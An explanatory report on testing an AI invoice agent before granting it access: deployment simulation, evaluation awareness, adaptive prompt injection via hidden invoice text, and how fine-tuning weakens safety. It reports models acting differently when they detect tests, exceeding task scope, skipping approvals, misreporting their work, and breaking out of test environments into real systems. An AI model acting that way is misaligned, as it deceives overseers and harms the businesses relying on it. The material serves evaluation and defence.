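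Dismissing the result because the product has classifiers would be equally wrong. The classifiers check for hacking, and paying the wrong toner order doesn't resemble it. A model that tends to go beyond what it was asked to do may also do so in an accounts department, where no classifier checks for that behavior.

### Replaying real conversations

Many safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote, or picked because they had caused trouble before. They are good for finding failures but poor for estimating how often failures will happen in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast that frequency for OpenAI's models:

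1. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grading model checked the replies for 20 known kinds, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies became the forecast.
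5. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model, so that the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models in use between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but reconstructed the earlier forecasts afterwards.

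When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right 54% of the time on the same categories. The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

For GPT-5.4, assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one took far fewer resources than the simulation and was nearly as accurate in most categories. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. However, it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those categories matter most to someone about to replace a model.

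The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the invoice company, which handles 24,000 invoices a year, had a forecast of one incident every two and a half years, an error of that size would mean about eight incidents a year.

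The main study also left out business accounts, other companies' software built on the models and any conversation with an attachment. Those exclusions cover nearly everything an invoice agent does. But the company can copy the method by taking last year's invoices, restoring the purchasing records as they stood when each one arrived, and letting the agent process them in a sealed copy of the systems. This would give a realistic rate for ordinary mistakes. It would reveal little about rare events, since Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. It also wouldn't test the agent against attacks aimed at it, because last year's invoices predate the agent.

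### When the test harness differs from the real one

Most of the largest errors in that study, including the 21-fold one, came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends that a test fit the system's actual setting and reflect how real users interact with it.

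Matching the setting is harder for agents, because the result of a tool call depends on the state of another system. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the results, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. They then showed another model a real ending and a simulated one for each session and asked which was real. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

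Using the real harness makes a test only somewhat more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) put models into coding harnesses that customers use, such as Claude Code, while another model still played the user and supplied the tool results. They asked the model under test to compare each test transcript with a real one and counted how often it judged the test more realistic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 9% to 21%. For the four other models, it reached only 2% or 3%. The models could evidently still tell that the user and tool results were simulated.

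The invoice company has an easier job. It can run the actual harness against copies of its purchasing and payment software, so nobody has to invent the results.

### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort sessions into tests and real use. In every conventional test set, it labelled at least 98.9% of sessions as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

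A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Results from simulated deployment were much closer to those from real use, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure of awareness.

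In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) show how this complicates a good result. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and was given tasks such as producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the model to be changed was the one being tested. Another model simulated the user and the tool results.

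An automated grader flagged a few sessions as sabotage. People reviewed a subset and judged every one a false alarm, so the study found no confirmed sabotage. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work, and a refused task gives no evidence about how the model would have done it. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the task might be a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

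Souly and colleagues separate two ways a model can tell it is being tested. The environment may contain clues, such as a tool result that looks fake, or the task itself may be unusual, such as a request that the model rewrite its own values. They largely fixed the first problem. When their improved harness ran everyday coding tasks, the best model could tell the sessions from real ones only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The sabotage scenarios remained easy to spot because of their high stakes. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it.

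Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, turn the worry into a quantity. Let $P_T$ be the rate of some behaviour under test conditions and $P_D$ its rate in deployment. Then

$$ED = P_T - P_D.$$

In one example, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of tests, and the highest acceptable rate in use is 10%. If test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, $ED$ (the test rate minus the rate in use) is $-0.20$, and the rate in use is $0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$, or 25%. The model would then pass the test despite exceeding the 10% limit in use.

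Adding more trials of the same kind doesn't reveal a gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in real work. Suppose half the trials look like tests and half look like real work. One model behaves perfectly in the trials that look like tests and badly in all the others. Another behaves well half the time in both. Each scores 50% overall, though the first is far more dangerous in use. Testers have to score the two conditions separately and compare the results.

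How much a gap matters depends on the claim. If the agent obeys a line of white text in a test, the test proves that this can happen, however the agent behaves elsewhere. But a gap weakens a claim about how often it happens, and a claim that the rate stays below a limit may be false. Vishwarupe and colleagues class the claim as undetermined if nobody can construct a realistic comparison.

The paper applies the scheme to published cases and makes no new measurements. A company doesn't know $P_D$ before deployment, so it can only estimate $ED$ by making some trials look as real as possible. The best evidence that the gap exists comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose again, so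 at least part of the improvement depended on the models recognising the test.

Telling a model what kind of situation it is in can lower or raise its compliance with harmful requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, 24 of which could tell tests from real conversations better than chance. Across 35 models, adding a note that a grader would assess the answer reduced compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. A note that the situation was real reduced it slightly more, to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. A model's skill at detecting tests was only weakly related to most of the other measures, so Nayan and colleagues warn against using any single awareness score to predict how safely a model will behave in use.

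More realistic tests can also uncover different faults. In tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, a model played the user, drafting several versions of each message and keeping the most lifelike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had tended to refuse when a test stated the harm openly, but in the more realistic tests it sometimes went along with harm hidden in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 more often skipped approval steps during long jobs and reported actions it hadn't performed. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic tests, partly because they left out the dramatic situations that had led it to act on its own.

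The invoice company has to worry about hidden harm in routine work, and realistic tests are easier to build because the work is so dull. The company should use plausible supplier names instead of "Test Supplier 1" and mix the hostile invoices with ordinary ones. A hidden instruction might still make the model suspect a test, but a real attacker's hidden instruction would look much the same and could well raise the same suspicion in actual use.

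### Attackers who adapt

Testing an agent on a fixed set of hostile invoices shows how well it resists those invoices, but a thief can buy access to the same model, try hundreds of wordings in private and send only the one that works.

Testers can narrow the gap by letting people attack the agent, see how it responds and try again. Reflection's report on Beam lists the company's own tests and a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for prompt injection attacks that work. The invoice company could give two colleagues a week with the sealed copy and a small prize for getting a wrong payment through. If they fail, that is better evidence than the agent correctly handling another hundred invoices from a standard set, but it doesn't give a simple percentage. The result also depends on how skilled the colleagues were, and a thief may be more patient than they were.

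### The case for using evaluations as a gate

These weaknesses all limit what a pass shows. A failure is often more informative, because a model that oversteps its instructions in a test it may have recognised is unlikely to be more careful in ordinary work. A company that skips testing will find the same faults after deployment, when suppliers' real money is at risk.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a test stopping a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests, which it disclosed on 28 September. The model sometimes went beyond the scope of a task without checking with the user, and it didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint, it also used external tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain,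 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation. She said that a model that persists with difficult tasks is more useful but may also be more likely to exceed its authority.

The decision had a commercial cost, since it came the day before OpenAI's developer conference. Access decisions also depend on whether an agent has these faults. An invoice agent that exceeds its scope and then misreports its actions would undermine both the permissions and the clerk's review.

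OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents the delay as time spent on stronger safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the new system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. It was also easier to jailbreak in early tests, and OpenAI then adjusted what the model refuses. Infobae reports that OpenAI is still investigating the omissions.

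The gate stopped one model partly for misreporting its work and let through another that reports its work less fully than its predecessor did. The second fault may be much milder. But Jain described the standard only in words, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met it easily or OpenAI accepted a little more risk. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests grow more misleading as models improve. That may be too pessimistic, but a given score justifies less confidence when the model is better at recognising that it is being tested.

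The invoice company can avoid some of this ambiguity by writing down its pass marks before testing, as it did in its table of tiers. UK AISI summarises similar advice from France's evaluation institute, which recommends working out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. If no result would make the company withhold access, the test doesn't determine whether the agent gets it.

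### Testing as a grant of access

Testing an agent requires giving it tools, credentials and something to act on. If the test environment is connected to outside systems, the agent has access to them before anyone has approved that access.

In 2026 this happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although the test was supposed to isolate them from one another. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models entered three real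 organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

Training carries the same risk. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot from an environment that was meant to be offline. According to Mint, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training only recently, after cutting off the models' internet access.

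Making these evaluations safer tends to make them less realistic. A model without internet access can't break into anyone's website, but its behaviour in that setting may be a poor guide to how it behaves online. Williams and colleagues face the same trade-off with live systems, where the harm a test is meant to predict could happen during the test. They compromise by giving the tool simulator read-only access to network services, which keeps some of the realism. The Medicare case showed that somebody still has to check that such access really is read-only.

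The invoice company should therefore treat testing as its own access tier, tier 0, with its own limits. The sealed copy should accept only test credentials, and the live systems should reject those credentials. An alarm should disconnect the agent automatically, because the agent could make many payments if an alert went unanswered for two hours. These precautions matter most when testers have removed the model's usual safeguards.

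### What 600 clean trials are worth

The company's table of tiers asks for no forbidden tool calls on 100 invoices with planted instructions. Suppose the company runs 600 independent trials instead, and no injection succeeds. If $p$ is the true chance that a hostile invoice succeeds, the probability of seeing no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

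$$(1-p)^{600} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/600} \approx 0.005.$$

This is where the $3/n$ shortcut used earlier for PAuth comes from. If the true rate were above 0.5%, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

Suppose the company expects 20 hostile invoices a month, or 240 a year. If the success rate is no higher than the bound of 0.005, it should expect at most $240 \times 0.005 = 1.2$ successes a year. If the payment system caps each payment at €500, the expected loss is at most €600 a year. With a cap of €50,000, it is at most €60,000. The test evidence is the same in both cases, and the hundredfold difference comes from the size of payment the agent is permitted to make.

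These are averages, so a bad year could exceed them. With an average of 1.2 successes a year, there is about a 12% chance of three or more in one year.

The next table shows how the expected annual loss changes if some of the assumptions fail. It leaves out any monthly limit on payments.

| True situation | Success rate | Loss with a €500 cap | Loss with a €50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 independent trials, attackers like those in the test | At most 0.5% | €600 | €60,000 |
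| 30 different attacks, each repeated 20 times with the same result | At most 9.5% | €11,400 | €1.14 million |
| An attacker finds wording that always works | 100% | €120,000 | €12 million |

The second row concerns whether the test cases are independent. If the testers wrote 30 attacks and turned them into 600 invoices by changing only the supplier's name, the agent may well respond to all 20 copies of an attack in the same way. If it does, the test provides only 30 separate pieces of evidence. The company should count distinct methods of attack as well as invoices.

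The third row is the adaptive attacker, against whom the 0.5% figure offers no protection. The €500 cap still protects the company, and the payment rule's monthly limit of €60,000 would cut the worst case in the right-hand column to €720,000 a year. A company with a €50,000 cap would probably need a higher monthly limit to pay its bills.

The calculation also assumes that the testers noticed every successful attack. If they checked only the payments, an agent that paid correctly but leaked a price list would pass, and a cap on payments would not limit that loss. Each cap must also limit the total loss from one attack. If one hostile invoice could trigger ten payments of €499, the first column would be too low by a factor of ten. The figure of 20 hostile invoices a month is a guess, and the true number might be much higher once thieves learn that an agent reads the mailbox.

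A company unsure about these assumptions can ask how wrong the test would have to be to make granting access a mistake. If the true success rate were ten times the bound, the company with the €500 cap would expect to lose €6,000 a year, which may be less than the agent saves in clerks' time, and the company with the €50,000 cap would expect to lose €600,000. The first company can therefore grant access on fairly weak evidence, but the second needs far better evidence than 600 clean trials.

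Both calculations also assume that the deployed agent is the one the company tested, which will no longer be true after the fine-tuning on 10 July.

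## How fine-tuning changes a model that has already been evaluated

On 10 July the invoice company fine-tunes its agent's model on past invoices and the purchase orders that clerks matched them to. The training software gives the model an invoice, compares its answer with the clerk's and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Over $N$ invoices, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average error

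$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an invoice, $y_i$ is the clerk's match, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $\ell$ measures how far apart the two are. This formula measures only matching. If an adjustment improves the matches but also makes the model more likely to obey a line of white text, the software will keep it, because nothing in the data penalises it.

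### Harmful and harmless training data

People can deliberately remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments that show this. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 harmful examples. Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned models that had refused every unsafe instruction, and afterwards the models refused only about 1% of such instructions.

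In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could do some of the same damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both gave more harmful responses, on average, after they were fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and instructions with answers. Lyu and colleagues found a similar increase in a Llama 2 model after training it on school maths problems.

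In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code then gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for this effect, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

A company could accidentally include harmful training data comparable to insecure code. If clerks sometimes paid invoices before the warehouse had recorded the delivery, the company's records contain examples of a skipped check. Training on those examples would reward the agent for skipping the check too. Nobody has shown that this would make an invoice agent careless about other rules, but Betley and colleagues' result is a good reason to test for it.

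### Which explanations have experimental support

One explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier behaviour as it learns something new. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuning it on its own answers. The training procedure was the same as before, but the material contained little that was new to the model.

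The model ended up much less harmful than it did after training on human-written answers to the same questions. After one pass through the Dolly questions, it was even slightly safer than at the start. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from unfamiliar content or style, and much less from the training process itself. This is the clearest controlled evidence for any of the explanations, although it comes from one small model.

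The format of training examples may matter as much as their subject. Fraser and colleagues also review work by He and colleagues, who found that, among harmless examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety most. An invoice is a list of items with a total. The finding doesn't prove that invoices are dangerous training data, but the company can't assume they are safe just because their subject is dull.

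Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the network, which an unrelated update could easily disturb. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, looked for neurons (individual units) whose activity best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then trained the model to refuse harmful requests by changing only those neurons. Across ten models, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, almost as low as the 1.0% they achieved by training all the weights. A small set of neurons can evidently control refusals, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing those neurons.

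A related idea is that refusal corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning moves the model away from it. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured how closely this direction in fine-tuned models matched the direction in the originals. Among derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, the match ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 (where 1 means identical), but it was only weakly related to how much a model's scores had fallen. For example, the direction had barely moved in a programming model called Sushi-Coder, but the model lost 13.5 points on safety. The company therefore can't use this measurement in place of testing.

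Han and Takahashi list several other explanations from earlier research. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a small change in how the model begins an answer can undo that training. Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and none yet lets a company calculate from its training data how much its model will change.

### How far the scores move

Behrouzi and colleagues also compared ten models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned and published. They gave each model 1,000 jailbreak prompts and counted how often it produced an unsafe answer.

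| Original model | Purpose of the fine-tuning | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian | 40.5% | 32.1% | −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Financial reasoning | 69.4% | 72.2% | +2.8 |
| gemma-2b-it | Japanese | 22.0% | 26.3% | +4.3 |
| gemma-7b-it | Korean | 34.0% | 38.6% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.1% | 70.7% | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 50.9% | 61.1% | +10.2 |
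| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical consultation | 54.2% | 64.7% | +10.5 |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2% | 39.9% | +14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Role play | 58.1% | 74.7% | +16.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning and science, in Chinese | 25.7% | 58.0% | +32.3 |

The average rose from 44.5% to 53.8%, but that describes few of the models well. The result fell 8.4 points for a model taught Russian and rose slightly for Japanese and Korean. The worst result came from training on reasoning and science, which sounds no more dangerous than mathematics. The original models and training methods also differed, so the table doesn't show the effect of the subject alone.

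The subject of a fine-tune can be a poor guide to how safe the resulting model is. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions on topics such as covert poisoning and lethal doses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of that model, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the questions, including 47.5% where its instructions were concrete enough to act on. Another medical fine-tune of the same model gave unsafe answers to 4.8%.

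To interpret the higher figure, a buyer would have to know whether UltraMedical's developers started from the pretrained or the Instruct version of the Llama model. The pretrained version, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, scored 59.7%, almost the same as UltraMedical. Li and colleagues list the Instruct version as the starting point. If that is correct, medical training removed nearly all of the earlier safety training. If the developers started from the pretrained version, there was little safety training to remove.

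Another medical model, Aloe-Beta, did start from the pretrained version, and its rate was 23.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to safety examples its developers mixed into the medical data. The choice of training examples may therefore matter more than the field the model is built for.

Controlled experiments also show large differences. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on four routine tasks, using 9,000 examples each time. The tasks included sorting news stories by topic and deciding whether a film review was positive. One of their safety tests, BeaverTails, measures how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of dangerous requests. Training on film reviews raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful answers from 34.0% to 61.5%. Training on yes-or-no reading questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 38.1% to 47.9% but lowered Llama-3-8B's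 from 40.7% to 35.6%.

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can give different safety results. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds, which are numbers that set the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They tested 150 saved copies of the fine-tuned models on 440 unsafe requests. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, one copy of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, a difference of about 40 answers.

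Some of that difference came from randomness in the answers, since a model may answer the same request differently each time. Fraser and colleagues found that results also varied between repeated tests of a single model, and generally varied more after fine-tuning. If the invoice company trains its model twice on the same invoices, a test of the first copy doesn't cover the second. The company should repeat the test several times on the copy it plans to use.

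A rough calculation shows what is at stake. The company's 600 clean trials gave an upper bound of 0.5% on the success rate of hostile invoices, which meant an expected loss of at most €600 a year with a €500 cap. Suppose fine-tuning raised this rate by the same factor as the unsafe answers of the two medical models:

| Effect of fine-tuning | Success rate | Yearly loss with a €500 cap | Yearly loss with a €50,000 cap |
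|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5% | €600 | €60,000 |
| Three times as high (1.6% to 4.8%) | 1.5% | €1,800 | €180,000 |
| 38 times as high (1.6% to 61.2%) | 19% | €23,000 | €2.3 million |

Nothing suggests that resistance to prompt injection changes by the same factors as refusals of medical questions. But with the lower cap, the company could survive even if it badly misjudged the effect of fine-tuning.

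### Reading safety scores alongside capability

A change in a safety score doesn't always reflect a change in safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. Four of the datasets contained questions whose answers a program could check, such as maths problems and multiple-choice science questions. After each of five passes through the data, they measured the model's accuracy on the task, the coherence of its text, and its responses to 1,840 unsafe requests.

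Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered the unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the model that graded the answers, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a reply of "B" to a request for poisoning instructions contains no instructions. Its training data probably included no similar replies. The models had lost the ability to answer an ordinary question, but the score made them look dangerous.

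Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results were also less worrying than those of Fraser and colleagues, who saw harmful answers increase whenever they trained a model on the original Dolly or Alpaca answers. In the Vishnubhotla study, harmful answers generally increased during the first two training passes and then declined. By the end, both of the larger models (8 billion weights each) were about as safe as when they started, and Qwen-3-4b was safer. Only the smallest model became more harmful on average. The two studies share several researchers, so the disagreement probably has more to do with differences in models, data and graders than with the researchers' views.

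Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by how well the model learns its task, as a real developer would, and then measuring safety at those settings. This avoids drawing conclusions from a badly trained model that nobody would deploy. It doesn't solve the grading problem, because even models that are accurate on their task can give meaningless answers outside it.

That problem complicates the results from Wang and colleagues, who also trained models on short-answer tasks, including the same yes-or-no reading questions. Their main grader rated about 43% of the answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models harmful, averaged over three test sets. A second grader, given a sample of 2,400 answers, rated 80 of them harmful, or 3.3%. By both graders' ratings, fine-tuning made the models worse, so the direction of the change is fairly credible. But if a company had set a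 limit of 5%, the models would have passed under the second grader despite far exceeding the limit under the main one.

The invoice company could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the agent replies to everything with an order number. It would never obey a hidden instruction to email the price list, so it would do well on that part of the injection test, but it also couldn't tell a clerk that two invoices conflict. The company should therefore test the agent on ordinary invoices alongside hostile ones, and have someone read a sample of the answers.

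### The shortage of evidence about agents

Nearly all these experiments measure whether a model answers harmful questions. The invoice company needs to know whether its agent will keep to its task and permissions when an invoice contains a hidden instruction. These behaviors can change independently. Yang and colleagues found that training a model to refuse harmful requests can leave it more likely to use needlessly powerful tools.

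The audit by Han and Takahashi is the closest to a study of agents. It includes three models that developers had fine-tuned for function calling (producing tool calls) and one fine-tuned for cyber security work. The table shows how each model's scores differed from those of the original model, with positive numbers indicating improvement.

| Fine-tuned model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyber attacks | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
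|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-FC (function calling) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (function calling) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (function calling) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| CyberXP Agent (cyber security) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |

All three function-calling models answered fewer harmless requests and did worse on knowledge and reasoning, though the size of these declines varied widely. Only one model refused more harmful requests. The Qwen model looks much safer in the first two columns, but it also refused far more harmless requests. An invoice agent that changed in this way might refuse to process a pharmacy's invoice because it mentions a controlled drug.

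These models have fewer than two billion weights, so a company would probably choose a larger one for payments. The first column averages scores over five sets of prompts, only one of which concerns prompt injection, so better refusals on the other sets could hide a drop in resistance to injection. None of the four columns measures whether an agent stays within its permissions.

A more useful experiment would start with one working agent and fine-tune its model on routine tasks, using several seeds. The researchers would run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, counting forbidden tool calls, successful injections and needless use of powerful tools. They would keep the harness and permissions fixed, so that any difference came from the model. The invoice company already has the sealed copy of its systems and the hostile invoices that such an experiment needs.

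### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning weakens refusals, a developer can try to restore them. The method in *SafeGene* does this with a small add-on to the model's weights:

1. The developer deliberately weakens the safety of a copy of the original model.
2. Training produces an add-on that makes the weakened copy respond to harmful requests as the original did.
3. The developer keeps the parts of the add-on in layers that react most strongly to harmful requests.
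4. The developer attaches these parts to each fine-tuned model in the same family and uses a few examples to adjust their strength, with one number per layer.

The resource-intensive steps happen only once per model family. Across five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, the average rate of harmful answers was 32.2% before fine-tuning, 39.9% after it and 28.4% after the repair. Accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90%. The repair lowered the rate of harmful answers by 21.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues warn that the method does not completely guarantee safety and that its effect on models using tools needs further study.

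The Safety Direction Adapter needs no training at all. Han and Takahashi record the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction $v$ of length 1. They then change selected weight matrices $W$ in the fine-tuned model by adding

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W).$$

The term $v^{\top}W$ picks out the part of the layer's output along $v$, and the change increases that part by a fraction $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.2$ increases it by 20%. The operator can remove the adapter if it causes trouble.

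The next table gives average scores out of 100 (higher is better) for four families of models. The harmless requests used in the tests look suspicious.

| Family | Safety: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Harmless requests: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
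| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

The repair raised safety in all four families, but the models also answered fewer harmless requests, enough to slightly lower the overall score in the largest family. Overall scores also fell for three individual Llama models, including Vikhr, a Russian-language model. In both this audit and the one in *NeST*, Vikhr was already safer than the model it was fine-tuned from before any repair, so a developer who applied the adapter to every model as a precaution would have lowered Vikhr's overall score.

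The size of these gains is uncertain. Han and Takahashi used three models as graders and took the majority verdict, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of answers. In some families, using a single grader could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. The prompts they used to find $v$ came from the same collections as the test prompts, although no prompt appeared in both sets. They also warn that someone could reverse the adapter's sign to weaken a model's refusals.

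*NeST* reports by far the largest repair. In each fine-tuned model, Behrouzi and colleagues retrained only the neurons they had identified in the original. Average jailbreak success fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, and no model exceeded 1.6%. They trained on plainly worded harmful requests and tested on disguised ones, which is a fair challenge. But both came from the same dataset, and the researchers didn't adapt the test prompts to the repaired model as a determined attacker would.

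A model repaired with any of these methods still needs testing, because the repair changes the weights again and can help one model while harming another. All three methods aim to restore refusals, so success would be weak evidence of whether an invoice agent obeys hidden text. They also require access to the weights, which a company that fine-tunes through a provider's online service may not have.

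A filter outside the model avoids one of these problems, because fine-tuning leaves the filter unchanged. Li and colleagues placed Llama Guard in front of OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, and the rate of unsafe answers fell from 61.8% to 0.1%. The filter also blocked roughly 7% of harmless clinical questions, returning a refusal with no medical guidance. For payments, the equivalent check is the rule in the payment system.

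### Whether a base model's results pass to its derivatives

Developers usually publish a model's safety information in a *model card*, a document that accompanies the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields about safety. But many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and described no tests.

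Chae and colleagues also describe how safety information becomes detached from a model as people modify and republish it. A developer downloads a model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result, perhaps with a new card that omits the original's test results. Copying the old results into the new card could be worse, because readers might take them for tests of the new model. The buyer of UltraMedical, for instance, might see the 1.6% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and take it for UltraMedical's own result.

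Their remedy is a standard safety card that lists a model's ancestors, describes how its developers trained it to be safe, and reports specific failures. They suggest that future systems could sign these cards cryptographically and carry the ancestry information through each round of fine-tuning.

Under a stricter rule, a safety document would apply only to the exact release that the testers examined. The document would include a *hash* of the weights, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if even one weight changes. Before switching the agent on, the company would calculate the hash of its own copy and compare the two. After the fine-tuning on 10 July, the hashes would no longer match, and the company would know that its 600 clean trials came from a different model.

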